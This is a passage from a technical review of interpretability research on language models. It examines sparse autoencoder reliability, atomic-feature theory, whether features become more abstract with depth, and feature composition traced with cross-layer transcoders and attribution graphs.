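Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at its random starting values. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on four common measures.

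| Measure | Random baselines | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is a causal test, and the baselines passed it as well as the trained dictionaries did. The baselines are not wholly random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, and every version still learns some of its weights from the model's activations. A dictionary with a fixed random decoder would also fail the stability test, because two sets of random directions in a space this large contain almost no close matches. The comparison casts more doubt on the usual measures than on the features.

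### What the reconstruction leaves out

Reconstruction error could mean a dictionary is too small or its form is wrong. Leask and colleagues' eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small suggest that size alone won't remove the error soon. As dictionary size increased from 768 to 98,304 features, with roughly 35 to 44 active per token, the average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced the error by 18%, but the last reduced it by only 6%.

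Engels and others found, according to Chanin and colleagues, that not all of an SAE's error is linearly decomposable. If so, some of the error is not a sum of further feature directions, and adding entries of the same kind would not capture it. A large enough dictionary would eventually capture the error only if it consisted of many rare features. Researchers who trace computations through SAE features often add the error back in to keep the model's output the same, but part of the computation then runs through a term that has no entry in the catalogue.

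A small error doesn't guarantee the right features, either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on them, each with the right number of features and the right average activity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8.

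In a second test, some features were far more common than others, as they probably are in language. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while the other three, including Matryoshka SAEs, found 7 to 9%. The features they found were mostly the common ones. The features did not form a hierarchy, so Matryoshka training had no absorption to prevent, and the test provides little evidence of how well it does that. The test does show that nested training does not solve the general problem of missing features.

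### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries could vary in many of these ways even if models do have fixed units. They assume that the representation of a text x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_M(x) a_M

The a's are fixed directions, one for each of M features. The z's are the features' strengths, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. The directions must be distinct enough to recover the strengths from f(x). If every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in the strengths, then no dictionary can reproduce f exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total would sometimes need at least 2K active ones. Peng and colleagues call the members of this uniquely economical dictionary atomic features.

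They then prove that a smaller dictionary, trained to nearly the lowest possible error, will contain the most common atomic features. If pᵢ is the probability that feature i is active, a dictionary of size m is certain to recover it when

pᵢ ≥ C × (sum of the probabilities of all features beyond the m most common)

where C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed only twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem promises, and the number of active features did not have to be exactly right.

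Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features to test the theory's three predictions about real models. They ran the tests on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

- **Common features persist as dictionaries grow.** About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE.
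- **Dictionaries trained on different texts overlap.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal components, an older way to find directions, the figure was at most 15%.
- **Large dictionaries contain both general and specific features.** For word prefixes, cities and biological species, detection was best on average at the two largest sizes, at every level of the hierarchy.

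The third prediction implies that a general feature lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Suppose a model has atomic features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for one feature learns a general pet direction. With room for two, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three separately. Peng and colleagues observed this sequence in the Gemini model for texts that begin with the letter "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of texts that activated the best "a" feature.

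| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, the larger SAEs also had more active features, up to 128 per text compared with 32 in the small ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too few active features may be the main cause of splitting. That would fit Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. But Chanin and colleagues also found that wider SAEs absorb more, which is harder to reconcile with this conclusion unless the number of active features has to grow along with the dictionary.

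The 70% persistence looks much better than the 30 to 42% of features that Paulo and Belrose found in both of two runs. Part of the difference may be because a small dictionary holds mostly common features and a larger one offers more candidates for a match. Frequency doesn't fully explain which features recur, since some of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one dictionary were active more often than those found in all nine.

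Peng and colleagues' results support a stable core of common features, but they don't show that these features are atomic. Peng and colleagues had no independent list of atoms for the two models, so they used features of the largest SAE as stand-ins when they broke down features of smaller SAEs. The whole-text vectors they studied may also be organised differently from the output of an MLP layer at one token, and they suggest testing the residual stream next.

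### Which uses of a catalogue hold up

A catalogue can still suggest which directions to test. A researcher can intervene on the model to see whether a direction has the expected effect, and the result does not depend on whether the feature is atomic or would appear in another dictionary. Likewise, if amplifying a direction reliably makes a model write about the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is useful for steering even if the model has no single unit for the bridge.

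Using one entry as a detector is riskier, especially when missing a case would have serious consequences. The feature described as "starts with S" does not activate on " short", and neither the description nor examples of texts that activate the feature show this. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no Gemma Scope SAE matched a trained probe at recognising first letters.

A dictionary with no entry for deception is also poor evidence that a model will never lie, since a larger dictionary, or one of the same size from another run, might well contain such an entry. Catalogues therefore don't support the hope, which Paulo and Belrose mention, that researchers could verify this from a full list of features.

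Feature counts are also unreliable. "Layer 20 has 300 features for emotions" describes only the dictionary used, because splitting can raise the number and absorption can hide general features. By contrast, each layer has a fixed number of neurons, although many neurons have several meanings.

Comparisons between layers can still be valid if they rely on features that recur across several training runs and dictionary sizes, and if a random network does not produce the same trend. Even then, stability may vary with depth. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle, while Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability generally increased with depth in their SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Using the same seed at every layer may also affect these comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the original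 Gemma Scope started from one seed, and they suspect that this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

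## Whether features become more abstract with depth

Nanda's third premise is that early layers represent particular tokens and spellings, while later layers represent meanings or situations. Researchers have measured abstractness in several ways. One is how much context a feature needs. The "ice cream" neuron needs two tokens, for example, while a neuron for British spelling needs many. Another is how closely a feature depends on the current token. People can also judge features from examples, as an annotator did by sorting Geva and colleagues' patterns into shallow and semantic ones. Finally, researchers can take a property that linguists consider simple or complex and find the layer at which a probe first decodes it.

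These measures can disagree. The neuron for British spelling depends on a long passage, yet Gibson found it in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. A feature near the output might raise the logits of all tokens that begin with "R". Such a feature concerns only a letter, but the model may need the whole text to work out which letter comes next.

Heap and colleagues compared trained models with random networks and found that features became less token-specific with depth only in the trained models. This is good evidence for a trend on one of these measures. But a feature can respond to many tokens without being abstract, as would a feature that activates at every third position in a text.

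### The hierarchy in image models

The expectation that features become more abstract with depth comes from convolutional networks, image models in which each unit combines a small region of the previous layer's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) showed what activates the units in each layer, from edges and corners in early layers to whole objects in later ones. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) sorted the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into families, such as curve detectors.

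Part of this order follows from the architecture. A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network takes input from only a few pixels, so it can't detect a whole dog. A transformer doesn't have this limit, because its first attention layer can bring in information from anywhere in the input.

Vision transformers, which use attention to process an image as a set of patches, help separate the two explanations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of three such models. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. One feature in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners but misses a corner that falls across several patches. A feature in layer 5 detects the foreheads of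 many different animals.

The order therefore also appears in a network whose first layer could use the whole image. It may be easier to learn local patterns first, or later features may depend on them. These possibilities can't be distinguished from the labels alone.

The researchers also rated how interpretable each layer's features and neurons were, without knowing which was which, and 16 people from outside the field took a similar test. Both groups found features clearer than neurons in every layer. The middle layers were generally harder to interpret than the early and late ones, and some of their features responded to vanishing points or to the narrow space between two objects. People therefore have the most trouble describing the intermediate features, which matter most for the idea that features progress gradually from simple patterns to objects.

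### The order of linguistic information in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for a similar order in language. Older language software often analysed a sentence in steps. It labelled each word's part of speech, worked out the grammar, identified who did what to whom, and then linked expressions that refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight such tasks on BERT's activations, without changing BERT.

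For each task, they trained a series of probes. The first used only the embeddings, and each further probe could use one more layer. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in the score from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

where both sums start at layer 1. Suppose a probe scores 60 on the embeddings and 80, 85 and 90 after the next three layers. The improvements are 20, 5 and 5, so the expected layer is (20 + 10 + 15) / 30 = 1.5. As a second measure, the researchers let one probe learn how much weight to put on each layer and took the average layer under those weights.

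On both measures, the 24-layer version of BERT followed the traditional sequence: part of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version had much the same order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

However, the steps overlap considerably. On the development set of OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts, the embeddings alone were enough to label 89% of parts of speech correctly. For many tasks, the biggest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights favoured layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for many examples and that harder ones need later layers. Syntactic information was mostly in a few layers, but for some semantic tasks the useful information was spread across nearly all of them.

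The order can also reverse within a sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) after the model had represented it as the thing being "smoked". Information about the sentence's structure seems to have helped BERT classify a single word, although the probes don't show that BERT used the information in this way.

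The averages also depend on the test sentences. Suppose a probe can solve easy examples of task A at layer 2 and hard ones at layer 10, and all examples of task B at layer 5. If 80% of the examples for task A are easy, its expected layer is 3.6, and it comes before task B. If only half are easy, its expected layer is 6, and it comes after task B. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examines what else influences such rankings. Tenney and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of an average tendency on their datasets than of a fixed sequence of operations.

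### Stages of inference

Deleting or rearranging layers avoids the need for probes. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either removed one block or swapped two neighbouring blocks in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They then compared each altered model's predictions with the original's, using text from a sample of one million tokens.

If f and g are the functions that two neighbouring blocks compute, the residual stream r becomes

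normal order: r + f(r) + g(r + f(r))

swapped: r + g(r) + f(r + g(r))

f deleted: r + g(r)

If neither block responds to what the other adds, swapping them changes nothing, and deleting f removes only f(r). If g depends on f's output, swapping them disrupts g, because g no longer receives that output.

The altered models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. In the middle layers, swapping neighbouring blocks did less damage than deleting a block. This suggests that neighbouring blocks there work largely independently, rather than each building on the one just before it. A block could still depend on one much earlier in the model, since a swap changes the order of only two blocks.

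The first layer was the main exception. Deleting or moving it made the model's predictions very uncertain. Lad and colleagues think it works more like an extension of the embedding than like an ordinary layer. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any layer other than the first hardly affected perplexity. It also cites an experiment by Veit and colleagues on image models, in which networks with skip connections tolerated the loss of a layer but convolutional networks without them did not. Skip connections carry a layer's input past it, much as a residual stream does. This is another reason to be careful about assuming that transformers share the hierarchy found in early image models.

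Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on these and other experiments. Some of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Merge tokens into words and names | Great sensitivity to deletion; attention to nearby tokens |
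| Feature engineering | Rest of the first half | Build features that depend on context | Better probe accuracy; little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into likely next tokens | More neurons that promote a set of tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove old features and adjust confidence | More neurons that suppress tokens than promote them |

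Lad and colleagues studied how models assemble words by comparing 16-token sequences whose last four tokens formed one word with sequences whose last four did not. In the sequences that ended in a four-token word, one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token. The last token attended most strongly to the word's first token, a pattern absent from the other sequences. Word assembly is the best-supported stage, since the token-merging neurons in SoLU models and the name-combining layers in *Fact Finding* are also evidence for it.

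Attention to the previous five tokens also fell with depth, which Lad and colleagues took as a sign that early layers handle local context. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that later heads might instead attend to more tokens at once, so each receives less attention.

The feature engineering stage matters most for abstraction, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lad and colleagues say that features progress from syntax to meaning in this stage, but they rely on earlier studies rather than their own measurements. Their logit lens results show only that the model has not yet begun to settle on a next token. A feature could be useful for later predictions without being abstract.

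The stages also overlap. Lad and colleagues averaged over many tokens and expect particular kinds of token, such as names in a factual question, to progress through the layers differently. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found stages at different depths in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. As in language models, deleting early layers did great damage, and neighbouring layers formed blocks with similar activations. But these models were much more sensitive to layer swaps than language models.

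### What dense features represent

The Gemma Scope SAEs show the change with depth more directly, because researchers can look for the same kinds of feature in every layer. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) does this in Gemma 2 2B for dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Other researchers had suspected that such features were artifacts of SAE training.

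Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the directions covered by dense features from the layer 25 activations and training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense ones still appeared. The model's activations therefore seem to contain something that leads SAEs to learn dense features.

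Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so if a model uses both the positive and negative sides of a direction, the SAE needs a feature for each side. The researchers looked for several kinds of dense feature across the 26 layers.

| Kind of dense feature | Where it occurs | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and paragraph position | Mostly before layer 10 | Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph |
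| Meaningful words | Early layers | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" |
| Context-binding | Middle layers | A topic that differs from text to text |
| Alphabet | Dense only in the final layer | First letter of the next token |
| Nullspace | Mainly the last layers | Directions with little direct effect on the logits; some regulate confidence |

Context-binding features are the most abstract of these, but they have no fixed meaning. A pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified such features and had another language model judge whether the new continuation resembled examples where the feature was active. The judge rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same context, and 53 to 80% when they came from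 other contexts.

A catalogue that gives each feature one description would misrepresent these features, even if every example in the entry were correct. The features might also have a general meaning that nobody has recognised, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out.

The alphabet features illustrate how the last layers return to tokens. Words and letters matter in the early layers too, but for a different purpose. Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" feature concerns the current token, whereas the alphabet features concern the next one. The alphabet features are about as simple as features can be, but selecting the right letter can depend on all the preceding text.

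Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that the dense features span in different layers. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 another, while the last few layers differed from both. This pattern fits a change from structure to content to output better than a steady rise in abstraction. However, dense features are only a small part of the catalogue, and the researchers explained fewer than half of them.

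### Features that persist or reappear

A residual-stream dictionary doesn't show which features are new to a layer. Suppose an early MLP layer writes a direction for "this text is in French" and nothing later removes it. SAEs for layers 5 and 20 could both learn this feature, even though layer 20 didn't compute it. If half of layer 20's features persist from earlier layers, the average abstractness of all its features will understate how abstract the new ones are. A dictionary for an MLP layer's output better shows what that layer adds.

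Researchers can look for persistent features by matching decoder directions between the dictionaries of two layers, as others have done for dictionaries trained from different seeds. A close match for the French feature suggests that both dictionaries found the same direction. A missing match is harder to interpret, because the feature may be gone, the model may represent it in a new direction, or the second SAE may have missed it. Balagansky and colleagues, and later Laptev and colleagues, matched SAE features between layers. But a high match rate may partly reflect how the dictionaries were made, for example with a shared seed, as in Gemma Scope.

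In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained SAEs at several layers of Pythia-12B and applied each one to the activations of the other layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 were highly active in the early layers, much less active in the middle and partly active again near the end. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around their own layers, while those from layer 30 remained active through the later layers.

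Sawmya and colleagues suggest that early and late layers both carry details of particular tokens, which the middle layers temporarily obscure. That would agree with the token-spelling neurons in the last layers of SoLU models. But the test is coarse, because each SAE had only 512 features, with one active at a time, and the activations came only from the last token of multiple-choice exam questions. An SAE trained on layer 0 may also give misleading results in the middle of the model, where the activations are very different.

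Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found a clearer progression among features that persist through training, rather than through the layers. They trained SAEs at four depths and seven points in the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. About 50 features in each model remained recognisable at four or more of the six points after training began. Those in early layers concerned byte boundaries and parts of words, those in middle layers discourse markers, and those in later layers more abstract properties of discourse.

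These features matter to the models' predictions. Removing all 51 from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for 49 similarly broad but less persistent features. Removing 52 narrow features had almost no effect. Early-layer features accounted for most of the 0.90 increase, and the byte-boundary features mattered more than those with a readable meaning. So even if features become more abstract with depth, the abstract ones aren't necessarily the most important.

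The study also links features in different layers that tend to be active on the same tokens. Both features might respond to the same words independently, so such a link does not show that the model computes the later feature from the earlier one.

### Whether deeper models use the extra layers

If abstraction depended on having many layers to build on, deeper models should represent things that shallower ones cannot. Sawmya and colleagues' comparison of ten Pythia models seems at first to support this. Fewer than 5% of the concepts studied, such as genetics or legal decisions, were active in models with up to 160 million parameters. The share rose to about 95% at 410 million parameters, where the number of layers doubles from 12 to 24.

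But they measured this with an SAE trained on the 12-billion-parameter model, after rotating the smaller models' activations to match. A small model might represent the same concepts in a way that no rotation can align with the larger model. The same problem affects their finding that most concepts became active partway through training, since the SAE came from the final checkpoint. Width also increases with model size, so the jump between model sizes is only weak evidence about depth in particular.

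Csordás and colleagues studied depth more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten primary-school maths problems and measured how the outputs of later layers changed. Layers in the first half had a large effect on later ones. Layers in the second half had little effect on each other, although skipping them still changed the prediction. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, most of the second half made almost no difference. The second half seems mainly to refine the prediction for the current token rather than produce results that the model reuses.

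Logit lens predictions supported this reading, as they began to resemble the final prediction at around the same depth. The output of whole layers also changed there, tending to weaken what was already in the residual stream for much of the first half and to strengthen it from the middle on. Gerstner and Schütze found roughly the opposite for single neurons. Both results can be right, because a neuron may strengthen the one direction it detects while its layer as a whole weakens the much larger stream.

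Next, Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems use later layers. They summarised this in a depth score:

depth score = Σ ℓ × e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

where e(ℓ) is the effect of skipping layer ℓ on the computation at later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If a harder question reversed these effects, the score would be 3. But the actual score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems, or with the number of steps in questions that require several facts. The researchers used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small increase or one that occurs only in some problems.

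Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. Tenney and colleagues' finding that language tasks occur at the same relative depth in both sizes of BERT is consistent with this. Layer 10 can therefore be at quite different stages of the computation in models of different depths.

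However, the best match may not be close. Anything new that the larger model computes might be in the part of its activations that the linear map fails to predict. The architecture also seems to allow using more depth for later steps, since small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on maths problems did so, at least in the four examples they examined.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It reports that models underuse their later layers across model sizes, types of training and tasks, but calls for better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses.

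All these measures describe whole layers, so they could easily miss a computation that uses only a few features. Researchers have traced such computations across several layers for individual prompts, including questions in which the model must find one fact before looking up another.

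## Whether later features are computed from earlier ones

Nanda's fourth premise is about composition, which means that a transformer computes later features from earlier ones. The order in which features appear across layers can't establish that one is computed from another, so researchers have to demonstrate the connection itself.

### The car detector

The standard example of composition comes from InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah and colleagues, describes a neuron that detects cars and gets much of its input from three neurons in the previous layer, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights amount to a simple rule for recognising a car, in which windows activate the car neuron in the upper part of the region it covers and inhibit it in the lower part, while wheels do the opposite. Barez and colleagues describe how Olah and colleagues developed such findings into the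 "Circuits" research programme, in which they viewed networks as compositions of interpretable features.

A similar claim about a language model requires several kinds of evidence:

- Researchers know what both features respond to, without having guessed it from the connection.
- The earlier feature's output vector raises the later feature's input.
- Both features are active on the same texts, since otherwise the model never uses the connection.
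- Changing the earlier feature changes the later one by roughly the expected amount.

A "circuit" originally meant a set of features and the weights between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that many researchers now use the word more loosely, for any set of components whose effects on one another they have estimated.

### The weight between two features

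For transcoders, the calculation is the same as for two neurons, with decoder vectors in place of output vectors and encoder vectors in place of input vectors. Leaving out normalisation, a source feature s contributes this much to the input of a target feature t in a later layer:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

If the source has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.3, the source contributes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the target's input. Suppose the target's other inputs and its bias add up to −0.5. The total is then 0.7, so the target is active, but it would be inactive without the source. If the other inputs and the bias added up to 3, removing the source would only lower the target's activation from 4.2 to 3. The same contribution can therefore determine whether the target is active on one text but only change how strongly it activates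 on another.

A feature can be computed from features in much earlier layers, not only the previous one, because the residual stream carries the output of all of them. In a 12-layer model, features could connect across 66 pairs of layers, and only 11 of those pairs are neighbours.

If the source is at an earlier token, an attention head has to move its output to the target's position. The contribution through one head is

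activation of s × attention weight × (encoder vector of t · W × decoder vector of s)

where W is the matrix that the head applies to the vectors it moves. With an activation of 4, an attention weight of 0.5 and a product in brackets of 0.6, the contribution is again 1.2. The product in brackets is the same for every text, but the activation and the attention weight are not. The formula accounts for what the head moved, but not for why it attended to that token.

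In a blind case study, Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to try to work out what a transcoder feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small detects, without looking at the texts that activate it. They traced its input back to simpler features, including ones for semicolons and surnames, and concluded that it responds to semicolons between academic citations in brackets. The texts that activate the feature most strongly confirmed this. The guess could easily have been wrong, so this is good evidence that the weights between transcoder features are meaningful. It doesn't show that GPT-2's own MLP layers compute the result in the same way.

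### Cross-layer transcoders

When researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature often appears in many of them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this may be because several layers in a row strengthen the same feature. In many models, the residual stream vector gets much longer from layer to layer, and each layer receives a rescaled version of it, so old information would fade unless the model kept amplifying it.

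A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent this whole chain with one feature. Each feature takes its input at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k r_k)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here r_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstructed output of MLP layer ℓ. Training minimises the reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

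The weight between two features is the sum of the dot products between the target's encoder vector and each of the source's decoder vectors for layers before the target's. If the source is in layer 1, the target is in layer 4, and the dot products for layers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weight is 0.6. A source activation of 4 then contributes 2.4 to the target's input.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

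### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers used only ones that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining it, and small errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

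The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add an error term to each reconstructed MLP output, equal to the true output minus the reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scale factors at their values in the original model. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold, so the contributions a feature receives from earlier features add up.

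The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on the prompt it was built for. This match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the error terms would make up for any gap between them, however large. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a function around a single point, which agrees with the function there but may diverge further away. To test whether the mechanisms match, researchers have to make the same change in both models and check whether they respond alike.

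### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows the computation the local replacement model performs on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge is one node's contribution to another's input, calculated as above and summed over the direct route and all routes through attention heads. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there.

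Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, by paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose an output token gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q. A third feature, R, supplies half of P's input and a quarter of Q's. R's influence on the output is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, although R has no direct edge to the output.

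By default, pruning keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The graph for one prompt about an acronym had 55 nodes after pruning with the default setting and 236 with a looser one.

The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. When the model is forming an acronym, all that matters about them is that the word starts with D, so they count as one unit. Grouping makes a graph much easier to read, but the groups depend on the judgement of whoever makes them.

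### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known graph, which shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital groups activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts alongside this two-step route.

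Lindsey and colleagues tested this by inhibiting one group of features at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the capital-promoting group weakened and the Texas features stayed about the same. Inhibiting the capital-promoting group led to completions that weren't capitals.

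They also replaced the intermediate step. They identified a group of California features using a version of the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacements that weren't US states sometimes worked too, but needed stronger activation.

The inhibition tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers set features to negative multiples of their original activations, because setting them to zero often does not change the output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is nearly certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, since the same weights determine both the edge and the effect of the intervention. Changes further along the path, especially in the model's answer, are more informative.

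The swap with California is the most convincing result because the swapped-in features came from another prompt and changed the answer to one specific word out of the whole vocabulary, "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer. The California features might have promoted "Sacramento" without the "capital" path, but the inhibition tests suggest that the model's answers also depend on that path.

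This is composition in the strict sense, but we can learn little about abstraction from it. Texas is larger than Dallas but not obviously a more abstract concept, and the final features promote a single word. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar structure when Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Haiku started the second line, features for that sound had activated more specific features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".

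Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes and call them existence proofs, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often models compose features. The other prompts are not evidence against composition, because the method might have missed it.

### Why addition needs an intermediate step

For addition, there is a mathematical reason to expect composition. A feature that took its input directly from features for the two numbers could not detect a sum of 5, because it could not respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues encountered the same constraint with the names of basketball players.

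A model can work out in two steps whether a sum ends in 5. Earlier features can each detect one pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, much as the "ice cream" neuron detects two words. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then take input from all of them. Ameisen and colleagues found features of both kinds in Haiku when they gave it the sum 36 + 59. A separate path estimated the size of the answer, with features for a sum of around 92. Features for 95 took input from both paths.

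Inhibiting the feature for the final 6 suppressed the "6 and 9" features and those for a sum ending in 5, but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions confirm that the paths are separate but don't support an exact account of the arithmetic.

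Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can plot a feature's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Before using these plots, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes. For example, relying on ordinary example texts, they mistook a "6 and 9" feature for one that detects a sum ending in 5, which merged two steps into one. Similar mistakes are probably harder to notice in circuits for behaviours such as refusing a request.

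### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph applies only to the prompt it was made for. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could show how features connect in general, but many of them are interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together.

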